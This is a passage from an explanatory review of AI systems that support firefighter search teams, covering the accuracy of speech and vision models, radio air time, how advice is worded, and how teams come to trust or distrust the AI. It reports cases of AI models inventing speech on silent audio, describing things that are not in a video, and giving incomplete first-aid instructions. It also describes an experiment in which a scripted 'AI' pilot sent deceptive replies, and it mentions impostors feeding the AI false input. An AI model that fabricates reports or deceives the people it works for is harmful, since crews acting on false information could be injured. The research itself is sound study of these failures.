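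*Fire360* (Tiwari, Masoud and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test to the search team's conditions. It used 228 videos of drills at a US firefighter training institute, many of them in smoke or poor light, and asked AI models questions such as whether the exit door was visible. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 53.8 per cent correctly, compared with 91.4 per cent for human experts. In the worst conditions, its accuracy fell below 10 per cent, while the experts stayed above 80. The test had only 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

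Locating objects was also difficult. Tiwari and colleagues had a detection model draw a box around a piece of equipment and measured how much it overlapped the correct box. The overlap was 68.2 per cent in clear scenes and 22.9 per cent in poor visibility. A searcher who follows directions that inaccurate may search the wrong side of the room.

These models are now old, and newer ones do better on many tests. *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (Hu and Chen, 2026) tested seven more recent models on thermal video, which shows heat and so works in the dark. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, chose the correct action from 20 options for 52.3 per cent of clips; guessing would score 5 per cent. Models often recognised large movements but confused actions that look alike, and some mistook staggering for walking. In a fire, a model that made this mistake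 could judge that a firefighter overcome by smoke was making progress. The videos showed volunteers acting in ordinary rooms without smoke, so the result can't be compared directly with *Fire360*.

Hu and Chen chose models small enough to run on a local computer. Larger models in a data centre might have done better, but the team would need a reliable link out of the building to use them. Enlarging the person in the picture improved the small models' accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points, and showing them more than five frames a second added almost nothing.

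Video from body-worn cameras is also hard for AI to interpret because the wearer is moving and the scene is often chaotic. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), written partly by employees of the body-camera maker Axon, reports that current models frequently overlook critical details in police footage. *Ego-EXTRA* (2025) tested models on questions about first-person videos of experts helping trainees. The models averaged 33.06 per cent and people 89.65 per cent, although most of these models were not the strongest available even then.

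Finally, the AI has to match words with pictures, for example to work out which room a searcher means when he says "clear". *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that processes body-camera sound and video together in 30-second windows and re-examines a clip before citing it. They built it for reviewing footage, when there is time for a second look. During a live search, a firefighter can leave one room and enter the next within 30 seconds, and the AI may attach his "clear" to the wrong one. Timing was a weakness in the thermal tests too. In longer videos, the models recovered only 30.2 to 51.8 per cent of events with the right action and object, even when Hu and Chen ignored timing errors.

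### How the errors combine

A team wants to know how often the whole report is right. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI hears the searcher correctly 90 per cent of the time, identifies him 95 per cent of the time and interprets the camera picture correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all three right is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.77

or about 77 per cent. Nearly one report in four contains a mistake somewhere, although no single step looks bad. Some of the mistakes will be harmless, and a step can occasionally repair an earlier one, for instance when the radio's identity corrects a misheard name.

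The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because the same conditions can affect several steps at once. A fire that fills a room with smoke also roars into the microphone, and a searcher who crawls fast pants into it and shakes his camera.

For example, the averages would stay the same if conditions were good for eight reports in ten and the AI succeeded at hearing, identifying and seeing 98, 99 and 98 per cent of the time in good conditions, and 58, 79 and 58 per cent of the time in bad ones. It would then get all three steps right for about 95 per cent of reports in good conditions but only 27 per cent in bad ones. The overall average would be 81 per cent, slightly better than the 77 per cent for independent errors. But a team told only the overall average would trust the AI too little in clear air and far too much in smoke.

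Shared noise also makes agreement between what the AI heard and what it saw a less reliable check. If smoke hides the bed, for example, a system that processes sound and video together may use the searcher's "clear" to interpret the grey image. The camera has then added no evidence, even though the AI may present the result as something it both heard and saw.

### Failures that nobody notices

When a firefighter misses a message, he may ask for it again, and his colleagues notice if he doesn't reply. An AI that misses the stairwell warning can carry on without anyone noticing. The leader heard the warning on his own radio, so he will probably assume that the AI heard it too and will speak up if a searcher heads for the stairs. Anura avoids this problem with its alert for unintelligible commands, described earlier, but the alert works because Anura is set up to receive orders rather than to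 monitor everyone's conversation.

The opposite failure is inventing speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) gave Whisper large-v3 recordings without speech, and it wrote words for 61.9 per cent of 42 near-silent clips and 89.9 per cent of 1,168 clips of other sounds. The part of Whisper that writes the text works like a language model, so when there is little evidence in the audio, it produces phrases that were common in its training. On a fire channel, it might write a short, plausible message that no crew member sent.

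How often a speech recognition model invents text depends on the audio and on what researchers count. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Whisper produced text for 40.3 per cent of recordings without speech. For recordings of people talking, the usual estimate is that about 1 per cent of transcripts contain invented content. The rate may be higher on a radio channel, which has many pauses and much noise.

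Training a model to stay quiet can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper retrained for Malay that wrote words for only 16.7 per cent of the near-silent clips. But it recovered only 41.1 per cent of phrases that someone had spoken, compared with 69.8 per cent for the original model. It also returned nothing for 58 per cent of clips in which a sound or word was repeated, which matters because a firefighter in trouble repeats "mayday" on purpose. Zolkepli then trained a model on both silence and real spoken examples of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. This cut invented words on near-silence to 2.4 per cent and raised recovery to 82.7 per cent, so developers can reduce both faults at once. But the model still wrote words for 47.8 per cent of a harder set of real recordings without voices.

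Transcription software can also replace what someone said with something more likely. The GDELT Project's *From LSM's To LMMs For ASR* ran an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, twice on the same news broadcast and found 441 differences between the transcripts. The model had also turned part of a discussion of California rent control into one about the state's power crisis. Newer models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are likely to be fluent. Readers have less reason to check a fluent transcript than a garbled one, and people under pressure check less anyway.

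Vision models have the same weakness. For *EGOILLUSION*, Seth, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) wrote questions designed to make models describe sights and sounds that were not in first-person videos. Even GPT-4o and Gemini, strong models at the time, reached only 59 per cent accuracy. Hu and Chen let newer models answer "none of the listed actions" or "cannot determine". When the correct action was missing from the list, Qwen3.6-27B chose one of these answers only 6.1 per cent of the time, so it would make many mistaken reports on a team's channel. RoboBrain2.5, a model for robots, had the reverse problem. It chose an action for only 3.2 per cent of the questions that did have a correct one listed, so it would rarely report anything.

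Many recognisers attach a confidence score to their output, which developers can use to discard doubtful messages. The idea has some merit, since in Indiana static tended to score low and clear phrases such as "copy that" scored high. But typical scores varied from place to place, and Gartner and colleagues warn that a cut-off suited to one site could discard valid messages at another. Such a filter reduces false reports but omits more valid messages without telling the team, and whoever sets the cut-off makes that trade-off for them.

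Some false input is deliberate. An outsider might transmit on the team's channel, replay an old message, imitate a member's voice or drown out real messages with interference. Someone could also feed the AI false positions or images. An AI that works from a transcript can't hear the speaker's voice, so it is less likely to notice an impostor, and a good imitation may also fool the people listening. Encryption and checks on each radio's identity keep many outsiders off the channel, but they protect less if a radio is lost or stolen. Before acting on a surprising order, a team member can call the supposed sender back, which takes a few seconds and works just as well if the order was genuine but the AI misheard it.

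## When should the AI speak, and what should it say?

On most radio nets, only one person can talk at a time, so everyone else has to wait while the AI speaks. If the search team's AI sends a four-second message every 30 seconds, it takes up about 13 per cent of the air time. If the team's talk already fills half of every minute, the AI uses more than a quarter of what is left.

A searcher who falls through a floor can't choose a quiet moment to call for help. Even if the AI always waits for a gap before it speaks, there is a 13 per cent chance that it will be talking when he needs to call. He would then have to wait two seconds on average, and four at most, for it to finish, but he may not wait. On a simple analogue channel, simultaneous transmissions can garble each other, so his colleagues may never hear the call.

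If the AI doesn't check for a gap, the risk rises to 7/30, or 23 per cent, because a three-second mayday would overlap with the AI's message if it started during the four-second message or in the three seconds before it. The AI might not notice the collision, because an ordinary two-way radio can't receive while it transmits. Some digital systems let a firefighter cut in with an emergency button, if he can reach it.

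### Who needs to hear it?

The AI doesn't have to say everything aloud to everyone. Each alternative saves air time but has its own weakness:

| How the AI delivers the message | Air time on the team's channel | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks to everyone | The whole message | Anyone who knows better can correct it | One error reaches everyone, and other calls have to wait |
| Speaks to one person on a separate channel | None | Spares people who don't need it | The others can't correct it and don't know what that person heard |
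| Shows it on a display | None | It stays there until someone has time to read it | Someone crawling through smoke may not look |
| Answers only when asked | The question and the answer | The team chooses the moment | Nobody asks about a danger they don't suspect |

A private message may save less air time than it seems to. If the AI privately tells one searcher to turn back, the leader may have to call him to find out why, and that call could take longer than the warning.

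A weak floor justifies speaking on the shared channel because it concerns everyone who might cross it. One searcher's low air supply concerns only him and the leader. The AI can show the list of searched rooms on a display for the leader, who is standing in the corridor and can look at it between calls.

### Pushing and pulling information

An AI can push information, giving it before anyone asks, or let people pull it by asking. *Communication Styles in Human-AI Teams Tasked with Urban Search and Rescue Missions* (Amresh, Cooke and Fouse, 2023) compared the two in the video game Minecraft. Four teams of three searched a collapsed office building repeatedly over four weeks, with text advice from a real but simple AI that followed fixed rules. In half of the games, the AI pushed advice when certain conditions arose, such as a medic having saved nobody for 30 seconds. In the other half, it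 advised only players who asked.

The AI sent an average of 26.4 messages per game when it gave advice unprompted and 6.8 when players had to ask. The teams followed a similar share of the messages in both conditions and saved a similar number of victims. Amresh and colleagues write in their abstract that people seemed to respond more to unprompted advice, but their results don't support this. The study is too small to rule out a modest difference, and the players were under no real stress and became bored and frustrated.

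These messages appeared as text, so they took up no air time. Read aloud at four seconds each, the pushed messages would have filled about 12 per cent of a 15-minute search and the requested ones about 3 per cent, not counting the requests. On these figures, a team on a radio net would do better with the quieter AI. However, the game itself alerted players to roof collapses and gas leaks, so they didn't depend on the AI for warnings of sudden danger. A searcher can't ask about a weak floor that he doesn't know is there. The AI should therefore push warnings of urgent dangers that the person at risk can't see, and leave most other information until someone asks.

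People also push information to an AI, and this might show that they trust it. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues tested this idea at Arizona State University in the early 2020s, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*. They counted "anticipatory pushing", or giving a teammate information because you expect them to need it.

Thirty pairs of volunteers, aged 18 to 33, flew a simulated drone and photographed targets along a safe route. In each pair, one volunteer was the navigator and the other the photographer. The supposed AI pilot was a trained experimenter who followed a script in another room. All three communicated by text chat.

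The first of the five missions ran normally. In the other four, the experimenters introduced failures, such as hiding flight information or powering down the screens. Sometimes the supposed AI also stopped responding properly to messages, or flew towards an enemy position while sending deceptive replies. After the first and fifth missions, the volunteers answered nine questions about their trust in each teammate, on a scale of one to five.

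When things went wrong, the volunteers pushed more information to each other, and the navigator also pushed more to the AI. The photographer pushed more to the AI too, but that increase was not quite significant (p = 0.060). Trust in the AI fell at the same time. The volunteers may have been telling the AI more because they were trying to control a pilot that had started to behave strangely. A fire service that treated frequent messages to its AI as a sign of trust could therefore mistake a loss of trust for a gain.

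The results for trust between the two humans are less clear. In their discussion, Bhatti and colleagues write that it tended to rise, and they link this to the extra pushing. But they also report that the navigator trusted the photographer significantly more in the normal mission than after the failures. In their abstract, they write that pushing to the AI fell, which contradicts their results. Because the normal mission always came first, the effects of the failures can't be separated from those of practice and tiredness during a seven-hour session.

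The supposed AI only answered questions about its own role and never volunteered information. The experiment therefore can't show whether an AI gains trust by volunteering what people need. Bhatti and colleagues define trust in a teammate as expecting him or her to volunteer such information. A search team that trusted its AI in this way would also assume, when the AI was silent, that it had no information they needed.

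### Advising search teams in a game

DARPA, a US military research agency, paid several research groups to build AI advisers for teams through a programme called ASIST. According to DARPA's *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams*, the programme aimed for software that could infer what people know and want, predict what they will need and act accordingly. It lasted four years and produced data from 1,160 Minecraft games, according to Arizona State University's *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024).

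In the third ASIST study, teams of three players searched a partly collapsed building for victims. Each team had a medic, an engineer who cleared rubble, and a transporter. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025) describes the players talking to one another aloud while an AI adviser sent text messages to one, two or all three of them. The study used six advisers, all real AI systems. They could follow every player's actions and field of view, but didn't know where undiscovered victims were. No smoke or radio noise interfered with what they received, so they had a much easier job than the search team's AI would have.

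Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, counted 2,067 messages in 232 missions, or about nine per mission. To see what the advisers had told the players, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*, sorted the messages into 14 types. About 30 per cent were praise or encouragement, and 19 per cent concerned the markers that players used to show what they had found in a room. The researchers then compared some of the types with the teams' scores in their second mission:

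| Type of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A nearby victim is ready to move | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Progress of the mission | Three minutes are left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Encouragement | Great job, keep going | 30.2% | −0.24 |
| What a player seems to think or need | You seem to need help with a victim | 14.5% | −0.29 |

A correlation of 0.32 means that differences in the share of information messages account for about a tenth of the variation in scores. The correlation in the last row is based on the number of such messages, and it almost disappeared (−0.08) when Williams and colleagues used the share instead.

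These figures don't prove that useful facts helped the teams or that encouragement hurt them. A team that is doing badly may prompt more messages about needing help, and an adviser that mostly sends encouragement sends fewer messages with information. Bendell and colleagues also found that encouragement was associated with worse results for only half of the advisers, and they warn that some of their findings may be due to chance.

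Players might have tired of the encouragement, though, because it was so repetitive. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) describes a mission in which an adviser told its team to keep going and do its best teamwork 38 times in 15 minutes. It also sent 11 messages praising someone for adapting. If each of the 49 messages took two seconds to say aloud, they would have filled about 11 per cent of the air time without telling anyone anything new.

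The six advisers asked for such different things that a single compliance rate would mean little. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) reports how 13 teams responded to one of them. In 18 missions, this adviser pointed out that a player was not answering a teammate's requests, and such lapses became less frequent in 12. In 20 missions, it suggested that someone help a player whose requests were piling up, and the problem eased in only two. The second message did not specify who should act, whereas the first was about a particular player's lapse, and this might partly explain the difference. Pynadath and colleagues suggest instead that the second message was irrelevant to the teams' plans. There were no comparable teams that went without the messages, so neither result shows how much the message itself achieved.

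There is little sign that advice improved performance overall. Pynadath and colleagues report that, across the programme, even teams with a human adviser did not do significantly better than teams with no adviser. The teams that used the researchers' own AI adviser scored lowest, although they had started with weaker gaming skills. That adviser also sent the fewest messages, so an AI that says less won't necessarily send useful messages.

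The ASIST advisers are now old, and current language models could certainly write less repetitive messages, but knowing when to send one is a separate problem. *Socratic* (2025) describes an AI coach that learns from earlier tasks how a team behaves and makes a recommendation only when it detects that the members are no longer working to the same plan. This seems a better reason to interrupt than offering encouragement. If two searchers are heading for the same bedroom and each thinks the other has gone to the next one, neither has any reason to ask.

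### Advice that sounds right

Even a well-timed message may contain bad advice, and the listener may not notice. In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response* (Grace, Son and colleagues, 2025), 25 students and university staff without first-aid training treated a mannequin with a bleeding shoulder wound. In these sessions, held in early 2024, ChatGPT-3 played the emergency call taker and spoke to them through a voice plug-in. The participants rated their workload at a moderately high 58 out of 100, but they knew nobody was in danger.

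Only five of the 25 stopped the bleeding correctly, by covering the wound and pressing on it firmly until the end. The AI told 96 per cent of participants to press on the wound but only 72 per cent to keep pressing. It also brought up tourniquets with one in five, although a tourniquet can cause harm if the injury doesn't call for one.

Participants trusted the AI about equally whether they succeeded or failed. On a scale from 5 to 25, their average trust rating was 18 for the five who succeeded and 18.6 for the other 20. The participant with the highest first-aid score rated the AI 14, while the one with the lowest score rated it 25. Without training, participants had no good way to tell whether the AI had left something out, and only 11 per cent of their turns contained a question.

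Some of the AI's wording was also hard to follow. In one session, it asked whether the victim was conscious and breathing, and the caller answered no. This could have meant unconscious, not breathing, or both, but the AI moved on to the wound without finding out. Later, it told her to stay on the line until help came and said goodbye in the same turn. On a noisy channel, an AI should ask about one thing at a time, using questions that can be answered clearly in one word.

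Trust was lower in sessions with more turns (a correlation of −0.52). Long conversations may have reduced trust, or people who were already having trouble may have talked longer. First-aid scores were higher when more of the AI's turns contained a command (a correlation of 0.52), which might suggest that an AI should give commands.

In an earlier phase of Amresh and colleagues' experiment, however, players followed information more readily than direct orders. A researcher posing as an AI gave 18 teams either orders, such as to go to the library, or information, such as that rubble was blocking one side of the building. Most of the players were experienced at Minecraft and may have preferred their own judgment, while Grace and colleagues' participants didn't know how to treat a wound. Trained firefighters are probably more like these players, so an AI on their channel should usually tell them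 what it has found and let the leader decide what to do.

Newer models would probably give more consistent first-aid instructions than ChatGPT-3 did, with fewer errors, but nothing in the experiment suggests that untrained people would notice the errors that remained.

### How much should the AI explain?

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model to describe how much a machine should reveal about itself. It has three levels. At the first, people learn what the machine is doing or proposing. The second adds its reasons, and the third adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. For the search team, the three levels might sound like this, at 150 words a minute:

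| Level | Radio message | Length | Air time if sent every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "All searchers, use stairwell one." | 2 seconds | 7% |
| 2 | "All searchers, use stairwell one. Smoke is filling stairwell two." | 4 seconds | 13% |
| 3 | "All searchers, use stairwell one. Smoke is filling stairwell two. It may be impassable in three minutes. One camera only." | 8 seconds | 27% |

The reason at the second level is worth two more seconds because the team can check it. The firefighter holding stairwell two can see whether smoke is filling it and tell everyone if the AI is wrong. If he hears only the order to use stairwell one, he may assume the AI knows something he doesn't.

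Some evidence from simpler machines suggests that explanations help. *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019), a US Army review, describes a 2003 experiment with an automated decision aid. People who received explanations for the aid's errors trusted it more appropriately, while some who received none distrusted it even when it was reliable. But a team doesn't need to hear such explanations during a search. It could learn in training, for example, that smoke makes the AI miss people.

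The third level, the forecast, takes twice as long again, and its value depends on who is listening. A searcher deciding whether to finish one more room needs to know about the three minutes, but someone who has already left the building doesn't. Designers have mostly applied the model to screens, where people can glance at the part they need, but on the radio everyone has to wait for the whole message. A sensible compromise would be for the AI to broadcast the first two levels and give the forecast to anyone who asks, or show it on the leader's display.

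Being too brief is also risky. Baker and colleagues cite the 1994 friendly-fire shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, in which misunderstandings were an important factor. They also cite an argument that machines on a team should be able to ask questions as well as answer them. If the AI's camera view of stairwell two is poor, it could ask the firefighter there whether the stairs are passable. Asking takes no longer than giving a warning, and the answer comes from someone who can see the stairs.

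### Voicing doubt and correcting mistakes

The transparency model places uncertainty at the third level, but a searcher may need to hear about it first. If the AI isn't sure what it saw, it can convey that by adding one word, as in "possible smoke in stairwell two."

Grace and colleagues suggest that an AI could add a short disclaimer, such as "This recommendation is based on partial information," but they haven't tested whether this works. The disclaimer takes about three seconds to say, and the listener doesn't learn from it which information is missing. In the same time, the AI could say "No one seen, bed hidden by smoke," and a searcher would know to go in and feel across the bed.

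A percentage is less useful on the radio. "Seventy per cent sure" sounds more precise than it is, because speech recognisers' confidence scores varied from site to site in the Indiana recordings, and a searcher can't tell which kind of site he is in. The team could agree on a few fixed words instead. "Confirmed" might mean that a crew member has reported something, and "possible" that the AI has inferred it. But if the AI calls nearly everything "possible", people will stop paying attention to the word.

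The AI will sometimes have to withdraw a message that the team has already heard. For example, it may announce that the second room is clear and realise 20 seconds later that the searcher meant only the wardrobe. By then, the leader may have sent the searcher to the next room. None of the experiments above measured how well people respond to such a correction, but ordinary radio practice offers some guidance.

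"Correction, room two is not clear" and "Correction, room two not searched" are poor choices because either one repeats the original mistake if the word "not" gets lost. "Correction, search room two" is safer and tells the leader what still needs doing. The AI should send it on the same channel as the original message, since anyone who heard the first may have acted on it. On a display, it should mark the old report as withdrawn, because the disappearance of a symbol is easy to miss.

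The AI also needs confirmation that the leader received the correction. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes how some ASIST games let players answer an adviser with preset responses. A single button on the leader's radio could do the same without using much air time. If the leader doesn't acknowledge the correction, he may still believe that the room is empty, so the AI should repeat the correction even if that means interrupting less urgent traffic.

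## How does a team's trust in the AI grow, spread and recover?

When the AI withdraws a report that a room is clear, the team also learns something about the AI. How readily each member acts on its next report depends on what they expected of the AI, how often they have known it to be right, and what their colleagues say about it.

Hoff and Bashir (2015), whose framework the National Academies committee cites, divide trust into dispositional, situational and learned layers. Kalluri's *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises these as stable differences between people, the effects of circumstances, and what people learn from experience. On the search team, the leader may like new equipment and the firefighter in the stairwell may dislike it, whatever this AI can do. Both may trust the AI less once smoke fills the corridor, and both will revise their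 opinions of it as they hear it get things right or wrong.

### Before the AI has said anything

Emergency crews often work with strangers, so they rely on swift trust, which forms immediately from roles and reputation. A firefighter who has never met the paramedic beside her knows roughly what a paramedic can do. She can infer much less from the label "AI", because one system may follow radio traffic well while another may miss half the words.

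She may rely on her experience with other AI systems. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teams, reports that trust and distrust carry over from one AI to another more readily than from one person to another. A phone assistant that keeps mishearing her could make her doubt the radio AI before anyone switches it on. A chatbot that writes her incident reports well could make her trust it, even though writing reports and finding people in smoke require very different abilities.

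People may also start out too trusting. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* summarises older experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people who had never used an automated aid tended to assume it was trustworthy. Once they had used it, they tended to rely on it too little, even when it outperformed them. This disuse disappeared when the experimenters kept showing people how the aid's performance compared with their own. Those aids did one narrow job, and an AI that speaks fluently might raise expectations further and so disappoint people more at its first mistake.

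The AI's apparent status can also affect trust. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people trusted human-like teammates more than machine-like ones, and lower-ranking teammates more than higher-ranking ones. A fire service could probably increase trust in its AI by giving it a natural voice and a modest title, but these changes wouldn't improve how well it hears or sees. The extra trust would help a crew that was ignoring a good system but harm one that was already relying on a poor one.

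Team size may also affect trust. PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* describes two experiments in which university participants took roles such as designer and software developer. In pairs, those playing the developer trusted an AI teammate less than a human one. In teams of three, with 318 participants, the researchers found no difference. A crew might therefore accept an AI more easily than one person working with it alone, but no one in these experiments risked injury if a new teammate was incompetent.

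### Learning from performance

A simple model shows how experience can change a person's trust:

Trust = (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

Someone with no experience of the AI starts with a trust of 0.5, as if it had already been right once and wrong once. After nine correct reports and one wrong one, trust is 10/12, or 0.83. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, trust is 10/14, or 0.71.

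| Reports the person has heard | Trust if failures count once | Trust if failures count three times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 right | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 19 right, 1 wrong | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 39 right, 1 wrong | 0.95 | 0.91 |

After one mistake, the AI needs ten more correct reports to regain the trust it lost if each failure counts once, and 30 if each failure counts three times. A short search may not include 30 reports, so the crew could finish it still doubting an AI that made a single mistake near the start.

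The formula simplifies the one in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), which describes trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1. The formula gives the curve's average for someone who starts with no opinion. As experience accumulates, the curve narrows and each new report moves it less. The full model estimates a person's trust from the robot's record, so nobody has to interrupt a busy operator with a questionnaire.

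Reputation counts in the model as imaginary experience. If colleagues' praise leads a new firefighter to start as though the AI had been right five times and wrong once, her trust begins at 0.83, and one mistake lowers it to 0.71. Without that expectation, the same mistake would lower her trust from 0.50 to 0.33.

The evidence supports counting failures more heavily than successes. The National Academies committee cites research from 1992 to 2021 that found automation's failures affect trust more than its successes do. Kalluri puts the ratio at about 1.5, citing a 2021 meta-analysis, but gives two different figures for the number of studies in it (69 and 142), so the ratio is uncertain. There is also support for slow recovery. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes research on AI advice in which trust dropped quickly when the AI became less accurate and only partly returned when its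 accuracy did.

The model does worse when conditions change. Suppose the AI has made 90 correct reports and ten wrong ones in clear air, so trust is 0.89. The team then enters thick smoke, and the next five reports are wrong. Trust falls only to 0.85, because the long record in clear air outweighs the recent failures. A separate count for smoke would put trust there at 1/7, or 0.14.

People often fail to judge an AI's reliability separately for each task. Kelly and colleagues found that people overestimated AI teammates, expected an AI that was good at one kind of problem to be good at others, and never fully learned its strengths. If an AI keeps a perfect radio log, a crew could therefore become too ready to believe its reports about a smoky bedroom.

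The formula also assumes that people know when the AI was right. If the AI reports ten rooms clear and is wrong about one that nobody enters, the crew counts ten successes and its trust rises to 0.92. Conversely, the National Academies committee points out that people may distrust an AI because it acts on more information than they have. For example, another camera may show fire beneath a corridor that looks safe to a searcher, so the AI tells him to leave. If he never finds out about the fire, he may remember the warning as a false alarm.

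The formula also doesn't distinguish a misheard street name from a missed casualty, and it can't represent suspicion, as when a firefighter thinks someone has tampered with the AI. The committee argues that distrust may be a separate state from low trust, and cites studies in which people split into two groups after a highly reliable system failed. If two members of a crew still trust the AI at 0.9 and two have dropped to 0.2, the average of 0.55 describes none of them. The leader needs to know who is in which group, because two searchers may stop at the AI's next warning while the other two keep going.

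Software updates also complicate trust, because the crew's experience is of the old version. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports that Bansal and colleagues found that an update meant to make an AI more accurate could reduce the team's performance if the AI no longer behaved as users had learned to expect. A crew that knows the AI misses people in smoke will feel across every bed in smoky rooms. If an update helps the AI see through smoke but makes it miss people under blankets in clear air, the crew will be careful in the wrong rooms until it learns the new pattern.

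### Five weeks with an AI teammate

Most studies of AI teammates last one session, which is too short to show trust developing. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, followed 17 teams of undergraduates through five weekly sessions, with data from 48 students. Each team discussed a problem by text chat for about ten minutes with "Alex Ivy", a real AI built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sessions were part of a university course and involved no danger.

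Alex decided when to contribute, for instance when a group agreed too quickly or someone fell silent, and the software limited it to about 30 per cent of the turns. In nine teams, it challenged the group with "what if" questions. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged contributions that others had ignored, but it could not propose solutions or judge ideas. It had no memory of individual students. The researchers loosened the restrictions on both versions after the first session, and they excluded the third session from their main analysis because of a technical fault.

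After each session, the students rated how helpful Alex had been. Their trust in AI before the course did not predict how high these ratings were or how they changed. Instead, the ratings rose and fell with how much Alex wrote in each session (p = 0.0005). Nixon and colleagues also found no sign that earlier impressions carried over to later sessions on their own. This is evidence against the counting model, in which every past success still matters, although students rating one session may not have been thinking about the others.

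Nixon and colleagues call the students "continuous calibrators", which seems too generous because the ratings followed how much Alex wrote, and a longer contribution can be a worse one, especially on a busy radio channel. The result suggests that a fire service needn't worry too much if some of its crew start out sceptical, since a few weeks of use may matter more than their initial attitude. However, with only 48 students, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of prior trust.

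Students found the challenging version of Alex much more helpful in every session (by 1.57 standard deviations). Some called the encouraging version an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet teams with the encouraging version rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher by the end. Alex may have gradually drawn in the quieter members. Alternatively, the students may have bonded over an AI they disliked, since the teams that found it least helpful improved most (a correlation of 0.64). A crew could similarly work better together after a month with an AI it has learned to ignore, so better teamwork would not show that the crew relies on the AI appropriately.

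### How trust passes from one person to another

On a shared channel, a firefighter can lose trust in the AI without seeing it make a mistake. Suppose the AI reports that a bedroom is clear, but a searcher then finds a child behind the bed. If he says on the radio, "It's got that wrong again," three firefighters who couldn't see the bedroom may stop believing its reports about any other room.

The National Academies committee reviews several studies of trust that go beyond one person and one machine. Montague, Xu and Chiou (2014) found that trust in a technology affects passive users, who depend on it without operating it, as well as operators. The firefighter in the stairwell may be a passive user, since he might never ask the AI a question, but its messages determine who comes down his stairs. Huang and colleagues (2021) developed the idea of "distributed dynamic team trust", in which trust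 changes and spreads across a network of people and machines. The committee also cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, which found that reputation is an important influence on trust in AI, and adds that gossip contributes to reputation.

*TIP* (2023) turns this into a formula for teams of several people and robots. When a colleague reveals how much he trusts the AI, the listener treats the remark as extra experience:

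Extra experience = c × (listener's trust in the colleague) × (colleague's trust in the AI − listener's trust in the AI)

Here, c sets how strongly remarks count. A positive result adds to the listener's successes and a negative one to the failures. The next table uses an illustrative c of 2 to show what happens when a colleague whose trust in the AI is only 0.1 says so on the radio.

| What the listener has heard from the AI | Trust before the remark | After a remark from a colleague trusted at 0.9 | After a remark from a colleague trusted at 0.2 |
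|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 9 reports right, 1 wrong | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 90 reports right, 10 wrong | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The remark lowers a newcomer's trust by about a quarter but hardly affects someone who has heard a hundred reports. New crew members should therefore hear the AI perform in training before they hear their colleagues' opinions of it. The model assumes that people report their trust truthfully, but a firefighter might exaggerate the AI's blunders to amuse his colleagues.

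Experiments suggest that a speaker's standing affects whether colleagues come to share his trust in the AI. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports an online experiment with people who had work experience and a second study that observed how people behaved towards an AI with a physical body. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own, but the relationship disappeared when participants considered the teammate less trustworthy. Because the second study measured both opinions and behaviour, a colleague's attitude may change what a searcher does as well as what he thinks. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, based on interviews with 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI.

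Distrust appears to spread more easily than trust. In *If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 40 participants flew simulated reconnaissance missions in teams of two people and one AI, with the teams linked in pairs. In earlier experiments with this kind of simulator, a hidden person played the AI. People judged their own team's AI mainly by working with it, but word of mouth had more influence between teams, particularly when it was negative. Participants also favoured their own team when deciding whom to trust.

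When one fire crew relieves another, the arriving crew hasn't seen how the AI has performed in this building, and a single "don't bother listening to it" from the outgoing crew may be enough to make them ignore it. The outgoing crew would do better to say what went wrong, such as "It missed a child behind a bed in smoke." The arriving crew then knows to search bedrooms by hand and can still use the AI's record of which rooms the first crew entered.

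Repetition can also make one mistake seem like several. Suppose a firefighter has heard nine correct reports and then hears three colleagues complain about the same error. If she takes the complaints for three separate errors, her trust falls to 0.71 instead of 0.83. If each complaint named the room and the time, she could tell that they were all about the same error.

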